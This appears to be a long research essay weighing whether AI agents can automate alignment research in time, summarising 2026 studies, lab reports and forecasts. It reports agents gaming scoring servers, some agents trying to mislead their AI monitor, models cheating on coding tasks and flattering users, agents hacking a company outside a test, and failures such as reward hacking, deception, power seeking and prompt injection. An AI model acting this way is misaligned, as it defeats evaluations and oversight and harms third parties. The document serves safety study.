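Both optimistic arguments depend to some extent on AI systems learning from work that people can check and then doing well on work they can't. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, thinks this is already happening. In a February 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, he compared reinforcement learning to the early days of pretraining. The first GPT model learned from a narrow range of text, mostly fiction, and didn't generalise well. Its successor learned from a much broader sample of the internet and could do things nobody had trained it for, such as continuing the pattern in a list of house sizes and prices. Reinforcement learning began with maths competitions, moved on to coding and is now spreading to many other tasks, and he expects it to generalise in a similar way.

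Amodei gave a 90% chance that AI systems would amount to "a country of geniuses in a data center" within ten years. The one fundamental uncertainty he mentioned was about tasks that are hard to verify, such as planning a mission to Mars, making a basic scientific discovery or writing a novel. He thought that if progress fell short, AI would do all the verifiable tasks but only some of the others.

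Patel replied that the emphasis on verification suggested a lack of confidence in generalisation, since people get good at both easy-to-verify and hard-to-verify tasks. Two months earlier, Patel (2025) had made a related argument in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, asking why companies were paying to train models on individual skills, such as using a web browser or Excel, if they were close to a system that could learn like a person. Amodei answered in the interview that companies don't need to teach every skill, only enough different ones for the model to generalise. *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei*, a LessWrong commentary, considers Amodei mostly right but adds that models work less well on tasks unlike those in training.

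*Where and What to Reward?* (2026) describes experiments on this question. Its authors trained versions of one fairly weak model on different tasks and then tested them all on maths, coding and open-ended questions. In one version, the model practised maths problems with answers that could be checked. In another, it practised chat questions, and a separate reward model scored its answers without ever seeing a correct one. The two versions compare as follows:

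| Test | Trained on checkable maths | Trained on chat |
|---|---|---|
| Maths (MATH500) | 79.8 | 79.2 |
| Coding (HumanEval), gain over the original model | +24.4 | +23.8 |
| Open-ended questions (Arena-Hard, adjusted for style) | 62.8 | 77.0 |

Maths training improved coding as much as chat training did, although its practice problems included almost no programming, so skill carried over from one checkable task to another. But the maths-trained and chat-trained versions differed widely in how well they answered open-ended questions, even after an adjustment for length and formatting. The maths and coding scores alone would not have shown which version gave better open-ended answers. Judges can compare chat answers fairly easily, so this wasn't a test on hard-to-supervise tasks. The results may be different for much stronger models with broader training, which is what Amodei is counting on.

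Bowkis and colleagues doubt that broader training will be enough. They accept that models do well on some fuzzy tasks, such as writing, but point out that people can judge writing quite reliably. They think the better explanation for this success is that developers trained the models on human feedback, or on the models' own criticism, for similar tasks. That method probably won't work on hard-to-supervise tasks, where people's feedback is unreliable.

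A more deliberate approach is to train on a checkable task that resembles the one people care about. Suppose developers want an AI to design experiments that reveal whether a model is honest. They could train it to predict the results of existing honesty tests, hoping it would learn what makes models behave as they do. But if those tests don't measure honesty well, the AI could predict them perfectly and still learn little about honesty. To find out whether the skill had carried over, someone would still have to do the hard work of judging the AI's new experiments.

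Bowkis and colleagues suggest two solutions. Researchers could understand generalisation well enough to predict when a skill will carry over, or they could get better at judging the real task. Carlsmith's plan uses both, so the main disagreement is about whether automated experiments on checkable tasks would produce that understanding of generalisation in time. Bowkis and colleagues propose a test that would help to settle this, in which researchers train models on different checkable tasks and see which models best reproduce recent research they haven't seen.

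Even successful experiments with automated researchers don't settle the question yet. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), for example, warns that its results may not generalise to open-ended research that is hard to supervise.

### How much conceptual work the alignment MVP needs

Carlsmith has met people who think conceptual research is the only kind of alignment research that matters and others who consider it almost irrelevant. He assumes that building a safe superintelligence will take a lot of conceptual research, but he is cautiously optimistic that people can build an alignment MVP mostly with the kind of experimental research they already do.

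This may sound circular, since the alignment MVP is meant to do conceptual research itself. Carlsmith compares it to physics, where people wouldn't necessarily need to make much progress themselves to build an AI that could do research. The comparison helps up to a point, but physicists can test an AI's theories by experiment. People would need another way to tell whether an AI was good at conceptual alignment research, which is why the tests with planted errors and past forecasts matter so much.

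Someone would still have to argue that the MVP itself was safe, and Carlsmith accepts that this is partly conceptual. He notes that engineers make similar arguments for nuclear reactors and aircraft, which most people don't think of as philosophical work. People might also be able to use the MVP without relying on its good intentions, if they could keep it from doing serious harm. He acknowledges that he could be wrong and that the MVP may require more serious conceptual advances.

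Leike seems to need less conceptual work at this stage than Bowkis and colleagues do, because he expects people to be able to read the AI's research and leaves the hardest questions to the automated researcher. Their chain of agents, each assessing its successor, requires sound judgments about the evidence from the first step.

Part of the disagreement is about what people would trust the AI to do. An AI that runs experiments for people to check one at a time needs much less conceptual work beforehand than one whose opinion people rely on when deciding whether to deploy its successor. Carlsmith's alignment MVP does all the cognitive work of alignment research, including giving such opinions, but an AI that only runs experiments for people to check could arrive sooner and still be very useful.

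How much a delay helps depends on when AI systems can take over the experimental work. Suppose slow progress on fuzzy tasks postpones the danger from year 4 to year 6, but AI systems can still take over experiments in year 3 and make research 2.7 times as fast. If a unit is a year's work without AI help, researchers finish 11.1 units, instead of 5.7 without the delay. Experiments need research taste too, so this help might also arrive late. If it comes a year late, they finish 9.4 units. If it comes three years late, they get no help before the danger arrives and finish six, still slightly more than without the delay.

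## How far hard-to-verify tasks slow the dangerous capabilities

Most of the examples so far assume that slow progress on hard-to-verify tasks delays the danger by two years. The actual delay depends on how much judgment the dangerous capabilities require and how far AI companies can get without it.

### The case for a shared delay

Capabilities research also requires judgment, and the AI systems that help with it have the same faults as the ones that help with alignment. Carlsmith points out that models already cheat on the kinds of coding task that capabilities research depends on. He also imagines a company asking its AI for an overall plan for building AGI. The AI writes a plan that fits the company's mistaken ideas about AI, and the plan fails. If cheating and flattery slow capabilities research, they also delay dangerous capabilities.

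Companies have strong commercial reasons to fix these faults, because customers want help with work that is hard to judge, such as product designs, business strategies and new approaches to curing cancer. Some of this work eventually has a measurable result, such as whether a strategy made money, but these results are too slow and scarce to train on easily. Carlsmith expects companies to try hard to automate research in fields like biology anyway. If judging biology research is about as difficult as judging alignment research, the methods they develop would plausibly work for both.

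One forum commenter similarly argued that ordinary science involves some conceptual work, so the market will push companies to make AI good at it. The commenter also argued that if large amounts of reinforcement learning don't make AI good at conceptual work, they probably won't make it very good at ordinary science either. Alignment research would then depend on the same improvement in AI as other research.

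Capabilities research might slow down more than alignment research. Rohin Shah, a research scientist on DeepMind's AGI safety team, commented on Wehner's forecast and contrasted quick alignment experiments with ever longer tests of capabilities. Companies can put a lot of effort into making the long tests faster or look for a cheap substitute, but they will probably have to do this again as models improve.

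Shah mentioned two exceptions. Researchers who make a model cheaper to train or run aren't trying to change what it can do, so they don't need to measure its abilities. Pretraining researchers can track how well the model predicts text, a good measure that takes little compute. These are large exceptions, because companies could keep improving models in both ways while tests of long tasks became slower. Another commenter expected pretraining data to start running out in the early 2030s, which would make that measure less useful.

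### Why the fix may not help alignment in time

Carlsmith takes limited comfort from the fact that hard-to-verify tasks hinder both capabilities and alignment research. Mistakes usually do less damage in capabilities research, because a company can recover from a failed training run but may not from a flawed safety assessment. So AI help could be reliable enough for capabilities research well before it is reliable enough for alignment.

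Companies' efforts to judge fuzzy work in other sciences could also produce results too late to help alignment research. Once AI can speed up AI research, companies may concentrate on that and leave biology for later, when most of the time for alignment research would be gone.

Alternatively, companies might never learn to judge hard-to-verify work well, and instead train AI on measurable tasks until it became capable enough in general to do the others well too. Carlsmith thinks this might require much more powerful AIs, which would be more likely to scheme. AI help with alignment would then arrive at the same time as the dangerous capabilities, or later.

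Another forum commenter doubted that the commercial fix would work for alignment, because an AI that can pursue long-term goals could learn to aim for whatever makes a human eventually approve. That would be good enough for capabilities research, science and enormous profits, but the AI would be seeking approval, not the result. This seems to be the most serious objection to the shared-obstacle argument. A company that sells drug designs needs the drugs to work and will find out whether they do. Commercial pressure is therefore strongest where someone can eventually check the result, and weakest for the judgments that go into an overall safety assessment.

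### Months of software, days of research

The argument for a long delay also assumes that capabilities research can't get far without good judgment. Greenblatt's April 2026 post for Redwood Research has some of the best evidence on this.

Greenblatt's estimate of a twentyfold advantage on checkable software tasks that need no new ideas compares time horizons. An AI's 50% time horizon on a type of work is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a person, at which the AI succeeds half the time. Greenblatt adds that success depends mostly on the task, because some are harder for the AI than others, and much less on luck. A one-month horizon therefore doesn't mean that an AI can do any month-long task if it tries twice.

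He had expected only about a fourfold advantage but now thinks well over a hundredfold is plausible. In early March 2026 he estimated that publicly available models had a horizon of between a month and several years on these tasks, and he expected it to reach years to decades by the end of 2026. The horizon for 90% success is much shorter, and he expected it to be only hours or days even at the end of 2026.

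He attributes the surprise largely to AIs using tests to recover from their mistakes. An AI that can keep doing this has no obvious limit on the length of task it can finish, so each doubling of the horizon becomes easier than the last.

Greenblatt's AI system made much less progress on a hard AI research task than on two large software projects, though the research task was just as easy to check. The software projects would take people three to 30 years of work, and the system appeared to complete three to 12 months' worth. In one, it came close to matching or beating a large commercial program in some respects, though it left bugs and missing features. On the research task, it made as much progress as a strong human professional would in a few days to a bit over a week. It was poor at finding good ideas and choosing which to investigate, and it spent most of its time on small adjustments.

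The research task was to improve something that people had already optimised well, so it may have been unusually hard. Nobody else can repeat the comparison, because Greenblatt keeps the exact tasks secret. But both kinds of task were checkable, so the difference suggests that a good test doesn't make up for a lack of ideas.

His figures allow a rough estimate of how far AI trails on ordinary work. In 2025 the horizon on METR's tasks doubled about every 3.5 months, so a twentyfold gap is a little over four doublings, or about 15 months. On randomly chosen tasks inside AI companies, the horizon is another two or three times shorter than on METR's, which adds four to six months. At the 2025 rate, it would therefore take a bit more than a year and a half for AI to do a typical company task as well as it now does a checkable software task. With a hundredfold gap, it would take more than two years.

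This is probably too optimistic about research, because taste is improving more slowly. If taste improved at half the speed, the same lag would last three years or more.

### What companies can speed up without taste

Greenblatt says that little current AI research consists of easily checked software tasks. Besides the optimised code described earlier, he lists internal tools with a clear specification and some experiments on prompts or agent scaffolding that have a cheap benchmark. Companies can also use AI to optimise some of their own AI products. Most other research either needs expensive experiments or takes judgment to plan and interpret. His first guess is therefore that excellent performance on checkable tasks alone would speed up AI companies moderately until something else held them back.

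Greenblatt isn't very confident in that guess, for two reasons. The first is that companies might reorganise their research around what AI does well. In an extreme hypothetical where AIs do checkable tasks a trillion times more cheaply and quickly than people but are no better than today's at anything else, he thinks AI research would still speed up enormously, perhaps through huge numbers of small experiments.

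In August 2026, OpenAI quickly redirected its computing power after restricting work on its Astra model for security reasons (*Research acceleration*, OpenAI, 2026). Over the following week, the computing power it used for reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59%, but increases for other models made up for about 85% of the fall. A shortage of good judgment is a different constraint from a security rule, but a company that can't use AI for one kind of research will probably use it for another.

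The second reason is that a lot of progress doesn't need much taste. Greenblatt thinks much of it currently comes from fairly uninteresting research, so very fast engineers with mediocre taste would still speed things up a great deal. With moderate improvements in taste, AIs might become such engineers. People would supply the ideas, and the AIs could do the equivalent of months of human work on large parts of a project.

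Using expensive computing power as well as top human experts do is much harder because it requires taste as good as theirs, which he thinks is at least several years away at the current rate of progress. This is the strongest evidence in his post for a real delay.

Even so, he raised his estimate of the chance that AI will fully automate AI research by the end of 2028 from about 15% to a bit less than 30%. By full automation he means that firing all the human researchers would slow the work by only about 5%. He gives a 30% chance to a weaker milestone, at which a company would be better off firing all the people who do its AI research than going back to the AI of 2020. His median date for that milestone is early 2031. He calls his guesses unstable, and they leave out any aggressive government action to slow AI down.

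Someone who thinks taste is improving slowly can still expect full automation fairly soon. But it will probably come after 2028, in large part because progress on taste is slow.

### What the laboratories report

OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it had built an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that does well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Its next goal is an automated researcher by March 2028, which would differ from the intern mostly in the judgment it needs. According to Fortune (2026), it would set its own research questions and run experiments with less human supervision.

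Before June, agents in OpenAI's research organisation worked fewer hours in total than people did, but by mid-August the organisation was running 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. Even so, over six months people intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge success and excluded tasks with uncertain outcomes.

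OpenAI sorted the agents' output by type of work. High-level planning was still a minimal share in August, although every type of work had grown since January. That small share is weaker evidence than it seems that agents do little planning, because a decision takes far fewer words than a program. But OpenAI says directly that people still set the research priorities, judge which results to pursue and decide whether to scale up a system.

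Anthropic published a different measure eleven days later. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. On Anthropic's scale, an AI leads a task when it can do most of it from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. More than 90% of the work was at this level or the one below, where AI does large parts of a task under close direction. None of the work was fully autonomous. Full autonomy would require the AI to identify the problem, decide what to do, test a solution and deploy it.

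According to *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its July records and sorted them into 542 categories at several levels of detail. Claude then investigated how people and AI had done each kind of task, and a separate copy of Claude rated the level of automation. Because Claude was grading work done by models like itself, the exact figure is somewhat uncertain. The rise from under 1% to 26% in six months is probably too large to come from grading errors alone, if Anthropic used the same method throughout.

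However, someone still has to write the high-level prompt. An AI can lead a task without knowing whether it was worth doing, so the index could rise a lot while people still made all the important choices. The index shows that AI is quickly taking over the execution of research, but it is much weaker evidence of AI's research taste.

Other figures from Anthropic bear on taste more directly. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a benchmark for the checkable part of research, in which AI systems rerun the code behind published papers and confirm the results. They succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and had nearly mastered the benchmark fifteen months later. gentic.news, summarising Anthropic's figures, reports a harder test, in which a model and a human researcher each chose the next step in a research session. The best model's choice was better than the human's 51% of the time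 in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026.

This is evidence against a long delay. If models already choose the next step better than researchers do, taste on small decisions may be improving faster than Greenblatt thought. But choosing the next step in a session is a much smaller decision than choosing which problem to work on or when to abandon an approach, and Anthropic still considers those larger decisions human strengths. Small decisions also produce quick results that models can learn from.

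### Why faster research hasn't doubled the pace

In March 2026 Anthropic asked 130 of its research staff how much more they produced with Claude Mythos Preview, and the median answer was about four times as much. METR (2026) reviewed the section on AI research in Anthropic's February risk report and found that a similar staff survey provided little evidence about the level of risk, partly because people are bad at giving calibrated answers to such questions. It also criticised the report for overlooking the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before automating all of it.

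If AI were already speeding up progress that much, models should be improving much faster than before. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* argues that this faster improvement may have started with Mythos Preview. It uses the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, and concludes that Anthropic made at least half a year's normal progress in two months.

The jump doesn't seem to have lasted. Epoch AI, the research organisation that publishes the index, gave the best model a score of 150 in August 2025 (GPT-5) and 167 in September 2026 (GPT-6 Astra), a gain of about 16 points a year. In September 2026 Epoch put the trend over the previous two years at about 14 points a year. The pace may be slightly faster than it was, but it hasn't come close to a sustained doubling.

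Research is only part of what improves AI. *Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks* (Lermen, 2026) cites estimates that the world's AI computing power doubles every seven months and that better algorithms halve the computing power needed for a given performance every eight months. Together, these trends double "effective compute" about every 3.7 months. Faster research mainly affects the algorithmic trend.

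The next table shows what happens if AI speeds up algorithmic progress while computing power keeps growing at the same rate. This is a simplification, since better AI could also help design chips.

| Speed of algorithmic progress | Growth of effective compute | Time needed for what would now take four years |
|---|---|---|
| Same as now | Same as now | 4 years |
| 2 times faster | 1.5 times faster | 2.7 years |
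| 3 times faster | 1.9 times faster | 2.1 years |
| 10 times faster | 5.2 times faster | 9 months |

Algorithmic progress would have to go slightly more than three times faster for effective compute to grow twice as fast. Anthropic's index suggests that it hasn't sped up that much. If the 26% of work that Claude leads went ten times faster, the 64% or so on which it collaborates went twice as fast, and the rest stayed at human speed, then by Amdahl's law the whole would go about 2.2 times faster. Effective compute would then grow only about 50% faster. The real effect is probably smaller, because many experiments have to wait for computing power however quickly someone writes the code. The Decoder reports another bottleneck at Anthropic, where people can't review code as fast as AI writes it.

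The table also shows that poor taste in AI delays the danger compared with the most alarming forecasts, but not compared with today's pace of progress. Suppose that AI with excellent taste would make algorithmic progress ten times faster, and AI with poor taste only twice as fast. Poor taste then postpones the danger by about two years, from nine months away to 2.7 years away. But the danger still arrives more than a year earlier than it would if AI didn't speed up research at all.

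Nobody knows which row of the table comes next. The Institute for Progress' *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D* concludes that there is good empirical evidence of rapid progress towards full automation, but that much less is known about how much that automation would speed up AI capabilities.

### Dangers that need little judgment

Hacking is the clearest example of a danger that slow progress on hard-to-verify tasks barely delays, since an attacker can easily check whether a break-in worked. Greenblatt ran his system on fairly well-defended targets and found AIs quite good at hacking on their own, especially with moderate scaffolding, but he declined to publish the results. He attributes part of this skill to the models' knowledge of the field.

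OpenAI's highest rating for the cyber risk of its models rose from "High" to "Critical" in about seven months. In February 2026 it released the first model it treated as "High" risk for cyber attacks. On 7 August it had preliminary evidence that Astra might have reached "Critical", the next level up, and it confirmed that rating in September, according to its report *Path to Astra*. A month before the August finding, OpenAI's agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking skills.

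These agents didn't need good research taste to do damage. Poor judgment may make such incidents more likely, since an agent with better judgment might have recognised that the company was outside the test. Slow progress on hard-to-verify tasks therefore gives defenders little or no extra time.

Lermen argues that companies often create dangerous skills while training useful ones. In an experiment he cites, researchers trained open models on a stronger model's answers about chemistry. The open models became better at dangerous chemistry, even though the stronger model had safeguards against dangerous requests. Chemical and biological weapons also require laboratory work, which an AI can't check by running a program, so AI's limited practical judgment could slow this danger somewhat more than it slows hacking. But a person with the right training could supply that judgment, leaving the AI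 to supply only knowledge.

Slow progress on judgment should postpone some dangers much longer. For example, to do without people altogether, an AI would need to run factories, supply chains and perhaps a war. Greenblatt forecasts when AI will contribute more than people across all these activities, including strategy, tactics and logistics. His median is late 2034, more than three years after his median for AI research. He warns that subtracting the medians exaggerates the gap he expects. Only part of the gap comes from judgment, because the work also depends on robots and manufacturing.

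### Which delays to count

The delay to automated AI research matters most, because AI that can do its own research could quickly acquire the other dangerous capabilities. Part of this delay comes from AI's poor research taste and part from the cost of experiments, and these affect the time available for alignment very differently.

AI's poor research taste also holds back alignment research. If we count the delay it causes to dangerous capabilities, we should also count a matching delay to AI help with alignment. In the toy model, the two delays together add little or no usable time.

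The need for expensive experiments probably slows capabilities research more than alignment research, since many alignment experiments are small. Shah's point about long tests adds to this. If this need delayed the danger by a year and AI help with alignment still arrived on time, researchers would finish ten extra units with a tenfold speed-up, or 2.7 with the weaker one. This is the most useful kind of delay, though nobody has measured how long it is. It probably shrinks as companies buy more computing power. If computing power keeps doubling every seven months, within two years a company will be able to run an experiment that needs eight times the computing power it has today.

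Faster work on checkable tasks has the opposite effect. If it brought the danger forward by six months but did not also speed the arrival of AI help with alignment, researchers would lose five units in the tenfold case. Whether that happens depends on how much of alignment research the same AI systems can already speed up.

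## What AI agents have achieved in alignment research so far

In 2026 several groups gave AI agents alignment research to do and published the results. The agents did best on problems where a computer could score every attempt.

### A weak teacher and a strong student

People may one day have to train AI systems that know more than they do. Researchers study a small version of this problem by training a strong model, the student, on the answers of a weaker one, the teacher.

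They usually measure success by the performance gap recovered, a score that *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023) defined and Leike cites. The ceiling in its formula is the strong model's accuracy when trained on correct answers.

performance gap recovered = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher)

If the teacher gets 60% of questions right and the ceiling is 80%, a student that gets 70% right has recovered half the gap and scores 0.5. The score exaggerates small differences when the teacher is close to the ceiling. If the gap is four points, one more point of accuracy adds 0.25.

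The 2023 paper also warns that the test may be too easy. Strong models have already read a lot of text by people who know the right answers, so they may need little help to produce them. A model whose knowledge went beyond any human's wouldn't have had such text to learn from.

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave this problem to nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6. The teacher had half a billion parameters and the student four billion. The main task for both was to judge which of two chat answers was better. Each agent proposed ideas, trained students and sent the students' predictions to a server that returned the score. The agents shared findings on a forum and could reuse each other's code.

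Two of the researchers had already spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier work, and their best score was 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 after five more days and 800 hours of combined work, which cost about $18,000. In the example above, raising the score from 0.23 to 0.97 would raise the student's accuracy from 64.6% to 79.4%.

The comparison favours the agents in some ways. They started with the researchers' code, and if the two people worked eight-hour days, the agents put in about seven times as many hours. They could also submit unlimited predictions, so they were partly fitting their methods to the test.

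Some of the gain was real, though, because the best method also worked on new kinds of question. It scored 0.94 on judging maths answers. On judging code it scored 0.47, about twice the human baseline. The second method the researchers tried scored 0.75 on maths but made results worse on code. It relied heavily on the student's untrained guesses, which were much weaker on code.

The researchers also tried one of the agents' ideas, which had scored 0.78 on the chat task with the small models, on Claude Sonnet 4 using Anthropic's normal training systems. It improved the result by half a point, which could easily be noise. This isn't strong evidence that the agents' methods fail on large models, because the researchers tested only one idea and suspect that they asked the model for its preferences in too simple a way. But according to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the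 agents tend to exploit features of the particular models and data they work with.

The agents also cheated in ways that none of the researchers had predicted. On the maths problems, one agent noticed that the most common answer was usually right and told the student to choose it, which made the teacher unnecessary. On the coding problems, agents ran the code to see whether it worked. Others extracted correct answers from the scoring server by changing a single prediction, resubmitting and checking whether the score rose. The researchers tried to block these tricks, but the agents found new ones. Limiting submissions helped only when the limit was about ten across hundreds of hours of work.

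The researchers disqualified the cheating entries, which they could recognise because they knew an honest solution had to learn from the teacher. On a fuzzier problem, it would be harder to say which shortcuts count as cheating.

Anthropic chose this problem because it has one objective measure of success. Leike (2026), a co-author, wrote on X the day the study appeared that "most alignment research is not very crisp and requires research taste when evaluating". He hoped that progress on this problem would let agents work on fuzzier ones, where people can supervise them only weakly. For example, better methods might let developers train an AI to judge research plans even though its human supervisors often misjudge those plans. That depends on the methods carrying over to very different tasks, and so far they have carried over only some of the time.

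Wen and colleagues suggest that enough varied attempts may make up for a lack of research taste. Some human direction still helped a lot. The agents did much better when each had a different, vaguely worded starting point, because otherwise they all settled on similar ideas. Giving them a fixed workflow made them worse. Volume is a good substitute for taste here because an agent cost only about $22 an hour to run and training a student model took less than two hours. It would be a much poorer substitute if someone had to spend a day judging each attempt.

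### Ten alignment failures with benchmarks

Chen, Wen and Kirchner's *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (August 2026) applied the same approach to ten common ways that models misbehave. Another version has a more cautious title that describes the result better, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*.

Five agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each failure for up to 48 hours. An agent read a survey of earlier research, chose a method and wrote a short paper about it before seeing any results. An AI monitor then checked the agent's code for banned shortcuts, such as training on benchmark data or copying a stronger model's answers. If the code passed, the agent trained a small model for about 30 minutes, received the model's scores and started again.

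The researchers scored each method by how much of the gap it closed between the untrained model's score and a perfect score. A model that improves from 60% to 90% has closed 75% of the gap. Each failure had three to five benchmarks, which the researchers combined using a geometric mean. Closing 90% of the gap on one benchmark and 10% on another counts as 30%, and making no progress on one benchmark makes the combined score zero. The researchers also rejected methods that clearly made the model worse at maths, general knowledge or following instructions.

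| Failure | What the model does wrong | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Exploits a measure of the goal instead of doing what the user wants | 96% |
| Deception | States something it knows to be false when under pressure | 82% |
| Prompt injection | Obeys instructions hidden in data it is processing | 79% |
| Jailbreaks | Complies with a disguised harmful request | 67% |
| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group affect what it writes | 60% |
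| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information it shouldn't | 57% |
| Power seeking | Takes harmful or covert actions to gain an advantage | 41% |
| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source doesn't support | 40% |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it doesn't know | 39% |
| Sycophancy | Gives in to a user's mistaken belief | 26% |

For all ten failures, the leading method also improved the score on a benchmark that the agents had never seen. The methods still worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger. They also reduced misbehaviour in nearly all of the simulated conversations that Petri, an automated auditing tool, ran with the models. The largest of these models had only 14 billion parameters. In a separate week-long run, a team of 12 agents reduced all ten failures at once in a model with 72 billion parameters.

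When the agents optimised against only one benchmark, their improvements didn't carry over to other tests. So people have to build several good tests of a failure before the agents can do much to fix it.

### Why the comparison with 28 researchers isn't a contest

The study also collected 30 ideas from 28 people, who had worked on technical AI safety for an average of 2.5 years. Each had up to eight hours to devise a method for one of seven failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures, after an average of 6.4 hours.

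On deception, the agents closed 82% of the gap, while the best human idea that didn't damage the model's other abilities closed 51%. The best human idea did much worse on some other failures, closing 12% of the gap on sycophancy, 10% on jailbreaks and 2% on prompt injection.

Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison, because the human researchers couldn't see how their ideas scored and then improve them. Experienced researchers rarely expect a first attempt to work. The agents' result was also the best of roughly 150 noisy scores. If, for illustration, 150 methods were equally good and each score had a typical random error of five points, the top-scoring method would look about 13 points better than it is. That error couldn't explain the agents' 57-point lead on jailbreaks, but it could explain most of their 14-point lead on sycophancy.

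Chen and colleagues instead see evidence for a division of labour in which people build the benchmarks, agents search for promising methods and people refine those methods. An agent costs about $4 an hour to run, while the study paid its human researchers $150 an hour.

The researchers also compared 30 runs that each started from one human idea with 30 runs in which the agents chose their own direction, and the two sets did about equally well. Every run began with a survey of published research, so even the agents that chose their own direction had human ideas to draw on. On sycophancy, 98% of the agents' methods were versions of one published technique. The agents' main strength seems to be improving techniques that people have already invented.

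### A model helps to align a stronger one

In another part of the study, Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, which was slightly more capable than Sonnet 5. Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 solutions in 60 hours, and the best one closed 65% of the gap. The released version of Opus 4.8 closed 72% after Anthropic's full alignment training. Anthropic says Sonnet 5's solution used about one fifteen-thousandth as much data as that training.

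This resembles the chain in which each AI system helps to align its successor, but it tests only the easier half. Sonnet 5 improved scores on behaviours that people had chosen to measure, but it didn't have to decide whether Opus 4.8 was safe, which is the judgment that worries Bowkis and colleagues. Petri both guided Sonnet 5's work and measured the result, and Anthropic's full training covers much more than these ten failures. The early version of Opus 4.8 had already received some training relevant to alignment. Nobody tested whether the improvements would survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks.

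The researchers checked 1,601 agent transcripts for cheating and found it in 39 (2.4%). In most of these, the agent resubmitted the same method, hoping for a lucky score. In eight, it tried to mislead the AI that reviewed its proposals. None of the cheating methods became a reported result. The monitor could read the agents' reasoning, but Anthropic warns that future models may not reveal their intentions there.

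Chen and colleagues also see a reason alignment research may speed up less than capabilities research. Their agents could try hundreds of ideas because each took half an hour to test. But some serious failures may appear only when an AI works on a task for several days, and researchers might need many such runs to observe them reliably. Wehner's critics had argued that alignment experiments can stay short while capabilities tests get longer, though that advantage will shrink if the important failures also take days to appear.

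### Two research questions without a score

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.8, the model behind Chen's agents, two research questions that no benchmark could score. Both came from unpublished papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. The first, which is close to alignment, was how language models' personas are structured and how to control them. The second was how to detect when tables of data have changed too much for a model to handle them reliably.

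Each agent had six days, $3,000 to spend on AI use, and rented computing power. The original authors didn't hint at promising approaches, and the agents couldn't look up the original findings, which weren't public. The authors then graded each agent's paper as if reviewing it for the conference. The persona paper scored 2 out of 6 and the other scored 1, both clear rejections.

The agents had no trouble with the engineering. They reviewed the literature, fixed problems on the rented machines and ran hundreds of experiments. Nine of 11 colleagues had expected them to get stuck on technical errors. The original authors thought the agents' first hypotheses were reasonable and similar to their own early ideas.

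The agents did badly after those first ideas ran into trouble. One planned 42 hours of open-ended exploration but settled on a method after five hours. The other rejected all six of its approaches within 14 hours, using small tests on artificial data, and then wrote a paper arguing that no method of the kind it was looking for would work. One of the original authors called that conclusion "a huge leap". Both agents finished with more than half their AI budget unspent.

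AI reviewers repeatedly told the agents that their drafts weren't good enough, and noticed many of the problems that the human experts later raised, such as hand-picked data. But the reviews listed these problems among many smaller ones, and the agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims instead of starting again. If AI reviewers can tell good research from bad, companies could train on their verdicts and make open-ended research more like a checkable task. Kirgis and colleagues couldn't tell whether this is the case, since both papers were bad and the reviewers might reject every paper.

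The persona agent produced one finding that interested the experts. Training a model on harmful answers can make it misaligned in unrelated situations, but the agent found that training on only the style of such answers didn't have this effect. The result is small, but a human researcher could follow it up.

A repeat of the second experiment with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and different software failed in much the same way. The new agent did find real data, but it spent its $3,000 in just over two days and had little left to develop its best idea or write the paper.

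Two papers are a very small sample, and the experts knew that an AI had written the drafts and may have preferred their own approach. The core team is also publicly sceptical that AI will soon improve itself to superintelligence. The researchers couldn't test Anthropic's strongest model, and they plan to run more questions on newer models. But they did try to get good work out of the agents by extending their deadline and asking them to rewrite their unreadable first versions.

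The results probably differ from Chen's mostly because Kirgis's questions had no score, though the experiments also differed in other ways. Chen's agents could make 150 attempts because a computer judged each one. If an expert needed a day to judge each draft, 150 attempts at one of Kirgis's questions would take 150 days to judge. So trying many ideas and keeping the best, which worked well on measurable problems, isn't a practical way to make up for weak judgment on questions like Kirgis's.

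### Small safety projects

Greenblatt's experience suggests that AI can do more when the questions are narrower. His post for Redwood Research also describes attempts to automate small, relatively straightforward safety projects with models available in early 2026. Claude Opus 4.5 often skipped large parts of a task, but he mostly solved this with better instructions and software that organised the agents' work. The system could then complete pieces of a project that would take a person without AI help between a day and a few weeks.

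The agents' poor judgment became the biggest obstacle. They made somewhat bad choices or considered a result good when it wasn't. The person directing them often made up for this by having them work much more thoroughly, though many of the extra experiments had little value. This probably works when the main risk is a missing check, but less well when the question itself is wrong.

Greenblatt gives no scores, so his account is mostly useful as an experienced researcher's description of what goes wrong. He expects AI to soon be able to do many weeks of fairly well-specified safety research, and presumes the same of capabilities research that doesn't need large experiments. If he's right, this kind of AI help won't favour safety research much over capabilities research.

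### Progress that a pass mark hides

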